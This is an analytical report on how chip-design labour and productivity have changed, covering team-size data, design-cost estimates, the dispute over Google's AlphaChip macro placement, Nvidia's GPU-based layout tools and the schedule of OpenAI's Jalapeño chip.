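The four people in the first row are Federico Faggin, Ted Hoff, Stanley Mazor and Masatoshi Shima. From the 4004 to the 486, the team grew about 30-fold and the number of transistors about 520-fold, so each person accounted for roughly 17 times as many transistors. The team still grew by 21% a year. At that rate, a leading processor in 2026 would need about 130,000 designers. Counting ten people on the 4004 instead of four, to allow for draftsmen, lowers the growth rate to 15% and the projection to about 20,000. Either way, teams must have grown much more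 slowly after 1989 than before.

A very rough calculation shows how much productivity has to rise for that to happen. AMD's MI455X, an AI accelerator, has 320 billion transistors on 12 logic chips, according to Wong and colleagues, about 267,000 times as many as the 486. If AMD used a team of 120 for about as long as the 486 took, transistors per person grew by 40% a year over the 37 years between the two designs. A team of 1,200 implies 32%, and a team of 12,000 implies 24%, so the unknown size of AMD's team matters less than one might expect. A bigger problem, as with the 486, is that many of the transistors are in memory or in copies of the same circuit.

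Engineers on these teams also do narrower jobs than they used to. Gelsinger and colleagues recall that Intel's engineering culture once favoured the "tall, thin designer", whereas engineers now specialize in one part of the work and its tools. The roadmap credited the opposite change with a productivity gain in 1995. Both changes may have happened, at different companies or in different years, but the discrepancy is another reason to be careful with the roadmap's list.

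### Ordinary projects

For ordinary chips, the best evidence comes from the Siemens survey, which collects the peak number of engineers on each project. *Part 8* of Siemens' report on the 2022 survey shows that the average number of design engineers grew by about 2.7% a year from 2007 to 2022, and the number of verification engineers by 6.2%. The average project in 2022 therefore had about 1.5 times as many design engineers and 2.5 times as many verification engineers as in 2007.

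The previous edition gives slightly higher annual growth rates for 2007 to 2020, 3% for designers and 6.8% for verification engineers, as reported in Semiconductor Engineering's *Beyond The Water Cooler*. With 2020 averages of 10.3 designers and 11.4 verification engineers, these rates imply that an average project in 2007 had about seven designers and five verification engineers. The whole team grew from about 12 people to 22, or 4.8% a year.

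The two editions suggest that hiring slowed, though a changing mix of projects may explain some of the difference. Verification staff had grown 2.35-fold by 2020 and 2.47-fold by 2022, an increase of 5% in two years, compared with 14% at the earlier rate. A third of the chip projects in the 2020 survey had fewer than a million gates, many of them small sensor chips, and Siemens' *Part 7* describes a continuing increase in such projects in 2022. The smallest designs had about 10 engineers in 2020 and the largest about 34, so moving a tenth of the sample from the largest group to the smallest would lower the average by 2.4 people even if no team shrank.

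Teams designing leading processors differ from these averages. Siemens says that five verification engineers per designer is not unusual for processors. At that ratio, a team with 20 designers would have 100 verification engineers. If the designers also spent 49% of their time on verification, the 2022 average for designers, verification would take up over 90% of the team's labour.

One likely reason verification staff grew is that new processors no longer sped up the simulation of their successors as much as before. Simulators had become faster as processor clock speeds rose, but clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s. Semiconductor Engineering reports that simulation then couldn't keep up with the complexity of new chips, so companies turned to emulators and FPGAs. The survey series began at about the same time, so it mostly covers the years after this slowdown. Chips were also getting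 harder to check. About 52% of designs contained at least one processor in 2004, and by 2022 the same percentage contained two or more. The survey data aren't enough to separate the two causes.

### Complexity divided by productivity

If projects take the same length of time, the formula for the labour in a chip, given in the first section, turns into an identity for the growth of a team:

growth in headcount = growth in complexity ÷ growth in productivity

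Each term is a factor, so a doubling counts as 2. Suppose a company's new processor has four times as many gates as the one it designed four years earlier, and productivity grows by 31% a year, the roadmap's estimate. Productivity then rises about 2.96-fold in four years. Dividing 4 by 2.96 gives 1.35, so the company still needs 35% more people. After five such generations, the team is about 4.5 times its original size. Productivity would have to grow by 41% a year to keep the team the same size. If a competitor forces the company to do the same work in three years instead of four, the first increase rises from 35% to 80%.

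The identity holds by definition, so it can't show whether better tools kept a team small or managers cut the design to suit the team they had. It is more useful for finding inconsistent figures. Wong and colleagues estimate that complexity grows 50% a year and productivity 20%. At those rates, a company would need 18 times as many engineers after 13 years, but the average team in the Siemens survey grew 1.8-fold in that time.

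Both can be right if ordinary chips grow much more slowly than the most advanced ones. With productivity rising by 20% a year and staff by 4.8%, a company can design chips that are 26% more complex each year. Purchased blocks probably explain part of the difference too. Wong and colleagues estimate that a company itself designs only 20 to 30% of the RTL in most large chips, and the project's headcount excludes the suppliers' engineers.

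### What a new chip is supposed to cost

Where headcounts are missing, estimates of design cost seem to offer an alternative. The most widely quoted come from International Business Strategies (IBS), a consulting firm that gives a figure for each process generation. Generations have names such as 7nm and 5nm, with smaller numbers for newer ones.

| Process generation | IBS in 2020 | IBS in 2022 | Later IBS estimate |
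|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm | | about $40 million | |
| 7nm | $222.3 million | $217 million | |
| 5nm | $436.3 million | $416 million | |
| 3nm | $650 million | up to $590 million | |
| 2nm | | | $725 million |

The 2020 figures appear in Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Chips At 3nm And Beyond*. The 2022 figures appear in ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes*, which notes that they are maximum costs. IBS was forecasting in 2020 because the 3nm process was still in development, and it lowered its estimate by 9% over the next two years.

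These figures cover much more than designing a circuit. Shilov's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* attributes about $314 million of that total to software and $154 million to verification, which leaves $257 million for everything else. Even if better chip-design tools cut the cost of hardware design to zero, the company would still have to pay for the software, which is 43% of the total.

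Shilov's main objection is that the estimate is for a large chip designed by a company that owns no circuit blocks and develops everything from scratch. Few real companies fit this description, because start-ups license as many blocks as they can and big chipmakers already have working blocks and software. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* reports that IBS itself states this condition.

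Accounting for reused blocks can lower the cost estimate considerably. The 2nm estimate is $411 million without software. If a quarter of the logic is new and a reused block takes half as much work as a new one, as the Japanese group in the roadmap estimated, the hardware costs 62.5% as much, or $257 million. If reused blocks took no work, it would cost about $103 million. Reuse also seems to reduce verification work, since Siemens found that projects with very little verification typically combine existing, already verified blocks.

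People who have seen actual budgets report much lower numbers. Sperling's *How Much Will That Chip Cost?* (2014) found that the most advanced chips of the time were projected to cost up to $300 million but generally cost $20 million to $50 million, provided the company had plenty of blocks to reuse. In 2022, SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* called a popular cost chart incorrect. The firm had worked with several start-ups whose 7nm chips cost $50 million to $75 million, including all software, design and tape-out, which is between a quarter and a third of the IBS figure.

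The budget also limits how much design labour could have gone into the chip. At the roadmap's 2011 rate of about $630,000 per designer-year, including tools, $50 million to $75 million pays for 80 to 120 designer-years. The real number must have been lower, because the same money also covered the programmers and a mask set costing more than $10 million. By the rough estimate given earlier, the 486 may have taken 240 person-years. So a small company could apparently design a chip on an advanced process with less labour than Intel had needed in the 1980s, though the start-up's engineers could buy finished blocks and commercial tools.

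Chip design is still expensive. Shilov points out that large companies spend hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars on a platform, meaning a family of related chips and the architecture they share. For a company like Nvidia, $725 million may be too low for a whole product line and too high for any one chip in it. Budgets that stop at tape-out also leave out the work of finding and correcting faults afterward. Intel first powered on its Ice Lake server processor in December 2018 and launched it 28 months later, in April 2021, after six revisions, according to SemiAnalysis.

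Masks account for a growing part of the cost, and design software does little to lower their price. SemiAnalysis puts a full set at hundreds of thousands of dollars for processes from 90nm to 45nm, over $1 million at 28nm and close to $40 million at 3nm. Better verification can save a company from having to replace some masks, but the company still has to buy the first set.

IBS's estimates are also per chip, not per gate. A newer process lets a company put more logic on each chip, so the total can rise even while each gate becomes cheaper to design. The estimates are a reasonable warning to a newcomer planning a very large chip with nothing to reuse. But they are weak evidence of how fast design has become harder, because IBS assumes no reuse, while real companies have come to depend on it.

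### Research effort behind Moore's law

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that doubling the density of computer chips on the schedule of Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since density kept growing at a roughly constant rate, they concluded that each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to that growth.

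Bloom and colleagues calculated the number of researchers by dividing total research spending at more than 35 companies by the pay of highly skilled workers. A company that spends $1 billion when such a worker earns $100,000 therefore has 10,000 "effective researchers", even if half the money went on equipment. In their *Online Appendix* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019), they consider that college graduates may be less talented on average than they used to be, which would make wages for equally able people rise faster than their data show. Adding one percentage point a year to wage growth reduces the decline in research productivity to 5.8% a year. This corresponds to about a 12-fold increase in researchers over 43 years, instead of an 18-fold increase.

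Whose research they counted matters more for the question of chip design. Their narrow measure counts a share of each company's research spending equal to the share of its patents in the official class for semiconductor devices. That class mainly covers transistors and ways of making them, while patents on processor architecture and design software mostly belong elsewhere. The broad measure counts all research spending at specialized companies such as Intel, including the salaries of Intel's processor designers and verification engineers. Neither measure separates research on design from research on manufacturing.

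Transistor counts don't separate the effects of design and manufacturing, because they depend on both how much a factory can fit on a chip and how much of that a design team can usefully fill. If its factories set the limit, a company could double its designers' productivity without making transistor counts grow any faster.

Nintil, a blog about science and technology, objected that Bloom and colleagues' data were dominated by Intel and included companies such as Broadcom that had little to do with packing more transistors onto a chip. It recalculated the figures using only TSMC, which manufactures chips that other companies design, and the makers of manufacturing equipment. Their research spending, which included almost no chip design, grew about 15-fold from 1995 to 2015. After adjusting for wages, their research effort grew 8.1-fold, or 11% a year. The rise that Bloom and colleagues found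 therefore does not depend on design becoming harder.

The same blog reports that AMD's research spending rose 2.36-fold between 1996 and 2015, only about a quarter more than skilled wages, while Intel's rose 6.7-fold. But AMD gave up its factories during this period, and some of its research went with them, so the small increase doesn't show that its processors took little extra design work.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute the broader claim that ideas are getting harder to find. They matched patents to almost every US company that had applied for them and found that patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. They argue that Bloom and colleagues assumed a fixed relationship between new ideas and growth, so a weaker link between the two would look like a shortage of ideas. For chips, this mainly changes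 how to interpret the numbers. Semiconductor companies may be producing as many ideas per dollar as before but needing more of them for each doubling. The result also covers the whole economy, in which manufacturers' share of patenting fell from more than half in the 1970s to less than a third in the 2010s, so it may not hold for chipmakers.

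## Machine learning and graphics processors in chip layout at Google and Nvidia

Google and Nvidia have published figures for individual tools that use machine learning, graphics processors (GPUs) or both to lay out parts of their own chips. Industry totals can't show how much one new tool contributes to a chip. GPUs do many simple calculations at once, and AI companies buy them in huge numbers, so a layout program that runs well on them benefits directly from progress in AI hardware.

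### Placing the largest pieces

A large chip consists of dozens of blocks, which engineers lay out separately. One block can contain millions of standard cells and up to a few hundred macros, which are much larger ready-made pieces, mostly memories. The macros have to go in first, and software then fills the remaining space with cells.

Standard cells are so small that a program can treat them as points and fix overlaps later, but that doesn't work for macros. Moving a macro a short distance can push others aside or block the path of hundreds of wires, and engineers may not see the damage until software has placed the cells and routed the wires. According to *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021), engineers wait up to 72 hours for commercial tools to evaluate each attempt and keep revising the layout for months.

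The number of arrangements is also enormous. Google's public test case, a version of the open-source processor Ariane, has 133 macros. There are about 10^393 ways to assign them to the squares of a 30-by-30 grid if overlaps are allowed. Mirhoseini and colleagues compare such numbers with the 10^360 positions of the board game Go, though the size of a search is a poor guide to which method will handle it best.

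### How AlphaChip works

Google's program, later named AlphaChip, treats chip layout as a game in which each move places one macro. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

The program starts with an empty grid and places the macros from largest to smallest. For each one, a neural network gives every square a probability. The program rules out squares where the macro would not fit or would crowd the area too much, then draws one of the others at random according to the probabilities. After the last macro, a quick method treats the wires as springs and lets them pull clusters of standard cells into position. The program then calculates a cost:

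```
cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion
```

Wire length is the same rectangle estimate that TimberWolf used in the 1980s, scaled to the size of the chip. Density measures how full the most crowded squares are, and congestion measures how heavily wires would use the busiest parts of the grid. In one run on Ariane, the three values were 0.092, 0.509 and 0.829, which gives a cost of 0.761. The reward is the negative of the cost. If a layout does better than the network predicted, training makes the choices that led to it more likely.

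*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) uses weights of 0.5 for both congestion and density, on the advice of Google engineers. The Nature article gives 0.01 for both, and Google's released code used 0.5 for congestion and 1 for density.

This cost is a quick substitute for a full evaluation. The program needs tens of thousands of examples to learn from, and 10,000 evaluations of 72 hours each, run one after another, would take 82 years. The program also receives its reward only at the end. On Ariane, the first 132 moves bring no reward, so the program gets little information about which of them were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) gives this as the reason AlphaChip needs so many attempts.

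To apply experience from one chip to another, AlphaChip needs a description that works for any circuit, which it gets from a graph neural network. Every macro or cluster starts with a list of numbers for its type, size, position and connections. The network then computes a list for each connection from the lists of the two components it joins, and replaces each component's list with one based on the average of its connections' lists. If A connects to B, and B to C, then after one round of updates B's list depends on both A and C. After two rounds, A's list also depends on C, although no wire joins them.

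Google first trained this network to predict the scores of 10,000 finished placements. It then pre-trained the whole program for 48 hours on 20 blocks from its AI processors, called tensor processing units (TPUs). For each new block, the program trained for up to six more hours on that block alone.

### The results Google reported

Mirhoseini and colleagues compared AlphaChip's layouts of five TPU blocks with those of Google's engineers. The slowest signal missed its deadline by less in AlphaChip's layouts of all five blocks. AlphaChip's layouts had shorter wires on three blocks and used less power on three, but the total time by which signals missed their deadlines was greater on three. On average, wires were about 2% shorter and power was about 3% lower, and most of the power saving came from one block. The article's description of the layouts as "superior or comparable" to human ones is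 a fair summary of these results.

The times are less clearly comparable. The six-hour figure excludes 48 hours of pre-training, which Google could spread over many blocks, and the human figure of several months includes repeated rounds of revision with commercial tools.

Google used AlphaChip layouts in its products. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10 in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. Google also used seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the phone-chip designer MediaTek extended the method for its most advanced chips.

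The Nature article ends its summary by predicting a "symbiotic relationship" between AI and the hardware that AI helps design. But in the experiments it reports, the program ran on Nvidia GPUs and ordinary processors. Google was designing its chip on other companies' hardware, as Intel did when it used IBM mainframes to design the 386.

### How the dispute unfolded

The argument began inside Google. In a paper whose authors included Igor Markov, a second group of researchers there argued that a better version of simulated annealing, the method TimberWolf used, beat AlphaChip. Google declined to publish the paper in 2022 after a committee decided that the experiments did not support the conclusions.

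In February 2023 Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, released the first detailed outside assessment. They found that human designers, annealing and a commercial program from Cadence could outperform Google's released code. In June Markov's *The False Dawn* (2023) combined their results with those of the unpublished Google paper. Nature added a warning to Google's published article in September and opened an investigation.

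Nature removed the warning a year later and published an addendum in which the Google researchers explained more of their method. Google also released a checkpoint, a copy of a pre-trained network. Goldie and colleagues quote a Nature editor as writing that there was "little that actually needs correcting". Markov wasn't persuaded, and the final version of his critique, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), appeared in November. Goldie and colleagues replied that month.

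Markov also reported accusations of fraud from a former Google employee's lawsuit. Goldie and colleagues deny misconduct and cite a court declaration in which a Google investigator said the employee had admitted having no evidence.

Everyone in this argument has a stake in it. Kahng, who co-chaired the roadmap's design group, helped write RePlAce, one of the programs AlphaChip was said to beat. Markov held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software, and one of the two studies he relied on was partly his own. Goldie and Mirhoseini were defending their best-known work and have since founded a chip-design company. The experiments matter more than the credentials, and the most thorough came last. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues repeated their tests with changes meant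 to answer the objections.

### Pre-training

Goldie and colleagues objected mainly that the 2023 assessment left out pre-training and so tested a program with no prior training on chips. They compared this to judging a Go program that had not been trained on any games. They reported that on Ariane, AlphaChip needed 48 hours without pre-training to approach the results it achieved in six hours with pre-training. Cheng and colleagues had little choice at the time, because Google's website for the code said the company could not share a pre-trained model.

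The update used the checkpoint on three processor designs, each in three manufacturing technologies. The results partly supported the complaint. For BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in the oldest technology, using the checkpoint produced wires 31% shorter than training from scratch did. The checkpoint also worked on two other test cases where training from scratch failed, including an enlarged Ariane with 532 macros. On the ordinary Ariane, it made little difference to training time.

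Even with the checkpoint, AlphaChip usually did worse than annealing, which reached a lower cost in six of the nine cases and produced shorter wires in seven. The three cases where AlphaChip had the lower cost were all on MemPool, the largest design. The assessment reports that AlphaChip also had the smaller total of missed signal deadlines in six cases, though the published table seems to show five.

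The checkpoint was trained on TPU blocks, so these tests don't show how well AlphaChip works on the next version of a TPU. Markov accepts that training on earlier versions of nearly the same design can help, which is a sensible use of the program within Google. Outsiders can't check this because Google has not released the training blocks. When Cheng and colleagues tried to pre-train a network on variants of MemPool, training succeeded with three or four variants and failed with five or seven. They don't know whether more computing would have prevented the failures.

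### The computing budget

The 2023 assessment used 26 programs to collect practice runs, compared with Google's 512, and eight GPUs instead of 16. Goldie and colleagues also objected that it stopped training too early. The update raised the number of these programs to 256 and doubled the length of training.

Cheng and colleagues kept eight GPUs, partly because Google researchers had recommended that set-up in a follow-up paper. Goldie and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that more GPUs give better layouts, but eight was the largest number in that experiment. Results on Google's own version of Ariane are a more direct check. Google had published a cost of 0.787 for it, and Cheng and colleagues reached 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with the checkpoint. They evidently gave the program enough computing to match Google's result on a design of this size.

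Results for larger designs are less certain. Training sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded on the same machine with identical settings. The Nature addendum reports production use on blocks with more than 500 macros, so Google may have a more reliable set-up or be willing to wait longer. With the checkpoint, the 532-macro test took 189 hours.

The extra computing AlphaChip needs also makes it harder to justify. At the cloud prices used in the assessment, its 64-hour run on BlackParrot would cost about $2,100, and the 11-hour annealing run about $36. Cadence's program finished in 20 minutes.

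### Starting positions

Before AlphaChip places anything, other software groups the standard cells into clusters. Google's code adjusted these clusters using positions from a commercial design program, a step the Nature article did not mention. Critics suspected that the commercial program had already solved part of the problem. The 2023 assessment seemed to support them, because wires were up to 10% shorter with real starting positions than with every component starting at the same point.

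Goldie and colleagues replied that piling everything in one place simply ruins the grouping, and that the part of AlphaChip that places macros never receives the positions. When they left the positions out entirely on one TPU block, the wires became 0.8% shorter.

The updated assessment largely supports them. Cheng and colleagues tried four alternatives to the real starting positions on a 7nm version of Ariane, including no positions at all, and each gave slightly shorter wires. They note that the earlier test used older code, less training and a different manufacturing technology. Starting positions therefore probably don't explain AlphaChip's results, although outsiders have repeated the test only on a small design with identical macros.

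### Choosing what to beat

AlphaChip looked better in 2021 partly because its competitors were weak. Markov argues that Google's version of annealing lacked useful moves and a sensible starting layout, and that Google gave RePlAce clusters of cells, though its designers had meant it to place individual ones. In the update, 80 copies of the annealing program run in parallel. They pause nine times, and each time the eight best layouts replace the rest, an idea that dates from 1994.

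Goldie and colleagues had also objected to tests on old 45nm and 12nm technologies, since Google works at 7nm and below, where wires cause congestion sooner. The update added an academic 7nm technology and Google's own 7nm Ariane. The results on Google's design were:

| Method | Cost | Estimated wire length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip with checkpoint | 0.761 | 939 mm | 55 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.750 | 804 mm | 11 hours |
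| RePlAce | 1.219 | 952 mm | 2 minutes |
| Cadence's program | 0.946 | 745 mm | 1 minute |
| Human expert | 1.126 | 931 mm | under 12 hours |

Goldie and colleagues called the comparison with Cadence's program unfair because the program was secret and years newer than AlphaChip. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran three versions of it on the academic 7nm Ariane, including two that predate the Nature article. All three gave similar results, and the oldest produced wires 13% shorter than AlphaChip's.

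Google has contrary evidence. In a blind trial in 2020, its engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing their source. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with a few ties. Licence terms prevent Google from naming the programs, and nobody outside Google has the blocks. Both sets of results could be right if AlphaChip suits TPU blocks unusually well.

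Patrick Madden, another critic, asked in Communications of the ACM why Google doesn't run the public tests itself. Google's researchers have published results on Ariane and on a 2015 contest set, but Markov points out that the contest designs have only a few macros each. Cheng and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they knew of no published independent reproduction of the Nature results.

### A good score and a good chip

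A layout with a lower cost score doesn't always give better results. The human layout in the table has a cost score 48% higher than AlphaChip's but slightly shorter wires. Cadence's program also scores worse than AlphaChip, but its wires are 21% shorter.

Cheng and colleagues measured how closely the cost matched the finished results on 30 good AlphaChip layouts of the academic 7nm Ariane. They used a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orderings agree completely and averages 0 when they are unrelated. The cost had a correlation of 0.40 with the length of the finished wires and 0.05 with worst-case timing, measured by the worst missed deadline. Of two layouts, the one with the lower cost had shorter wires about 70% of the time and better worst-case timing about 53% of the time.

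Goldie and colleagues objected to a similar test in 2023 because it excluded high-cost layouts, and narrowing the range tends to weaken a correlation. But an engineer choosing among several good layouts faces the same narrow range. Goldie and colleagues also note, correctly, that language models learn well from a noisy signal, but that doesn't make the signal any better at picking between two finished layouts.

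Timing results also vary a lot by chance. In nine AlphaChip runs on this design, the total time by which signals missed their deadlines ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Five TPU blocks are too few to establish small differences in timing when single runs vary this much.

The same cost function is still in use, and a 2026 public contest scored layouts with it. *How team Archgen Ranked First*, by naveenvenkat, describes a winning system that proposed changes to its own placement program, ran the full set of tests and kept only changes that improved the overall result. The expert-level placement paper suggests learning the reward from human layouts instead, because experts also consider things the formula leaves out, such as power supply.

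### Cell positions as network weights

DREAMPlace is a faster way to use GPUs for layout, and it doesn't need to learn from earlier chips. It is a GPU version of RePlAce's approach, which moves all the cells at once by following the slope of a cost function.

Suppose one cell at position *x* has wires to fixed points at 2 and 8. With squared distances, to keep the arithmetic simple, the cost is:

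```
cost  = (x − 2)² + (x − 8)²
slope = 2(x − 2) + 2(x − 8)
```

If the cell starts at 9, the slope is 16. Moving the cell against the slope by a tenth of that amount takes it to 7.4. The slope there is 9.6, so the next step takes it to 6.44. Further steps bring it close to 5, halfway between the points. A real chip has millions of such positions to adjust at once. If the function being minimized counted only the wires, the cells would pile up, so it also includes a penalty for crowding. RePlAce calculates this penalty as if the cells were electric charges that repel each other.

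Training a neural network works the same way, except that the numbers being adjusted are the network's weights and the quantity being minimized is its error. DREAMPlace's developers therefore wrote the placement problem in PyTorch, a standard program for training networks, and added a few hand-tuned routines. PyTorch calculates the slopes and runs the computation on a GPU. AI researchers had already developed most of the software that makes this fast.

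The survey *Machine Learning for Electronic Design Automation* (2021) reports that DREAMPlace ran more than 40 times as fast as placement programs running on several processor cores. Both the hardware and the code were new, so the comparison does not measure the effect of GPUs alone.

In Cheng and colleagues' tests, RePlAce needed at most 53 minutes for placement on one processor thread. A 40-fold speed-up would cut that to about 80 seconds, saving less than an hour in a process where a full evaluation can take days. The larger benefit is that engineers can try many more layouts. Nvidia's AutoDMP does this by running DREAMPlace repeatedly with different settings, using the results to choose the next settings.

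DREAMPlace treats macros much like cells, and Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, noted in 2023 slides that this makes it hard to turn the result into a legal layout. Kahng and Wang (2025) adapted the approach to AI accelerators in *DG-RePlAce*, a GPU placement program that takes advantage of the chips' regular grids of processing units.

The two lines of work have partly merged. Goldie and colleagues now recommend DREAMPlace for placing cells after AlphaChip has placed the macros. Cheng and colleagues left this combination out of their main comparison because they were testing the method in the Nature article.

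### Nvidia's own chips

Nvidia is the clearest current example of the design loop because it designs new GPUs with software that runs on its existing ones. All the figures below come from Nvidia, which profits when other chip companies buy GPUs for the same purpose.

Whenever Nvidia adopts a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw its library of 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells. In PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised*, Dally says that this used to take eight people about ten months and now takes one GPU a night. The program, NVCell, uses reinforcement learning to correct layouts that break the factory's rules. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, the program receives a reward for each violation it removes and a small penalty for each step, so it learns to find short repairs. Unlike AlphaChip, it gets feedback throughout the task, and a rule checker can determine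 exactly whether a repair worked.

An earlier account, NVIDIA's *Silicon Express Lanes*, described cutting months of work by ten people to a couple of days, with engineers still drawing a few difficult cells by hand. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU-powered AI is creating chips with 'better than human design'* reported that NVCell could convert 92% of the library without errors. In a library of 3,000 cells, that leaves 240. If Nvidia still had to finish those by hand at the old average rate, they would take one person more than six months. NVCell may have improved since then, but the automatic part may not account for all the time the library takes.

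Nvidia's other claims cover smaller tasks. PrefixRL designs adders and similar arithmetic circuits, and Dally puts the results at 20 to 30% better than human designs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU powered AI improves GPU designs* reports that a trained model cut one common design task from three hours to three seconds. Engineers presumably still need a more exact calculation before tape-out. In 2026 Dally said that AI was still a long way from designing chips without people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*.

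### Shorter projects or better chips

The cell library used to take 80 person-months, or about 6.7 person-years. A leading chip project that employs 300 people for two years takes 600 person-years, so eliminating all the library work would save about 1% of the labour, and less per chip if several chips share the library. Mirhoseini and colleagues estimated that AlphaChip could save thousands of hours per TPU generation. If it saved 5,000 hours, that would be 2.5 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year, or about 0.4% of a project that size.

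A small saving in labour can shorten a project if everyone else is waiting for the work. A cell library that takes ten months could delay the first chip on a new process, because engineers need the cells before they can finish a layout, though they can write and verify RTL in the meantime. Neither company has published a schedule showing how many days the new tools took off a whole project.

Google DeepMind says that AlphaChip accelerated the design cycle. Markov complains that the Nature article never broke down the time it claimed to save, so readers can't tell how much of the old schedule was spent on design changes or waiting. The only dates available are the tape-outs that Goldie and colleagues list for TPU chips with AlphaChip layouts, in August 2020, September 2021 and October 2022. Both intervals were 13 months, although AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks in the first chip and 25 in the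 last. These dates show no acceleration, but three dates are weak evidence, and Google may have fixed the launch schedule for other reasons.

The tools may have done more for the chips themselves. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaChip's layouts had shorter wires than its engineers' layouts in all three TPU generations, by a growing margin. Shorter wires generally reduce power use and delay. Markov suggests that AlphaChip was used in TPUs because companies like to try out their own inventions on blocks that don't limit a chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues reply that the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts and would not risk a multibillion-dollar product to support a research paper. The rising number of blocks laid out by AlphaChip makes their account more believable, at least as evidence that the layouts were good enough, but it doesn't show whether annealing or a current commercial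 program would have done better on the same blocks.

Fast layout could also let architects compare more designs before choosing one, using the time saved to improve the chip instead of finishing sooner. Mirhoseini and colleagues considered this a major benefit, because properly evaluating a single architecture had taken months of human work. Dally has a commercial reason to prefer using the time this way. In Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia shows new research on using AI to improve chip designs* (2023), he said that transistors were no longer getting cheaper with each new process, so further gains in value had to come from cleverer design.

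## OpenAI's Jalapeño and chips designed by AI agents

OpenAI has published how long a whole chip project took, something Google and Nvidia have not done. Jalapeño, its first chip, is built for inference, which means running trained AI models. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the project had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with its own models speeding up parts of the work. The company believes nobody has developed an advanced, high-performance custom chip faster.

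### Nine months or sixteen

Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a SemiAnalysis article, put the project at about 16 months. They count from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, to the tape-out in November 2025. OpenAI's engineers described the chip in August 2026 at Hot Chips, an industry conference. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), they counted nine months from the first RTL and showed a timeline on which the architecture concept dates from late 2024. The three starting points give three durations for the same project:

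| Starting point | Date | Months to tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| First hires | mid-2024 | about 16 |
| Architecture concept | late 2024 | 11 to 13 |
| First RTL | about February 2025 | 9 |

The February date comes from counting back nine months from the tape-out. Measuring design time from the first RTL leaves out the months in which people decided what the chip should do and compared ways of doing it. A team that makes more of these decisions before writing RTL will report a shorter design time, even if the whole project takes as long.

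The analyst firm Futurum, in *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, considers 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out fast for a leading AI chip. Over the same span, Jalapeño took 11 to 13 months, which is 28 to 54% shorter. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that OpenAI cut typical development timelines in half, near the top of that range. Even a 28% saving would be large, but the estimate depends on an analyst's rule of thumb for what is normal.

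The project's length also depends on which event counts as its end. OpenAI also wrote "from design to production in nine months" in its June announcement, but Shan and colleagues expect production to grow gradually during 2027. OpenAI plans to start using the first chips by the end of 2026, about 29 months after the first hires.

A revised version of Jalapeño, called B0, was already in the factory in August 2026. Shan and colleagues report that it does about 25% more work per watt than the first version, A0. A0 works and runs large AI models, but if OpenAI waits for B0 before starting production, Jalapeño will not count as a first-silicon success, and a fair measure of the schedule would have to include the second version.

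The short schedule does not appear to have produced a poor chip. In tests on three public models, A0 did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. OpenAI supplied the numbers, and Shan and colleagues watched some of the runs in its laboratory. They think Nvidia's newer Rubin is a fairer comparison because it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño. Compared with early Rubin results, Jalapeño produced more output per watt and about the same per dollar.

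### What the models contributed

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI shortened the cycle of changing, measuring and checking the circuits, and that it also improved the arithmetic circuits themselves. The paper gives figures only for the improvement to the arithmetic circuits.

In August OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI had reduced the area of the vector units by 8% and the matrix engine by 10%. The vector units apply one operation to many numbers at once, and the matrix engine does the multiplications that dominate AI models. OpenAI did not specify the voltage, temperature and manufacturing conditions behind the figures. These matter because a circuit can be smaller if it runs more slowly. However, OpenAI also said that the new blocks had better timing and used less power.

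In November OpenAI published a fuller technical report. *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article about the report, puts the saving at 13% in the vector units and still 10% in the matrix engine. These newer figures cover only the area of standard cells. If standard cells fill about 62% of a vector unit and memory fills the rest, a 13% saving in cell area is an 8% saving in total area. The two percentages would differ less for the matrix engine if it consists almost entirely of arithmetic. This would reconcile the two accounts, but OpenAI may instead have revised its estimate.

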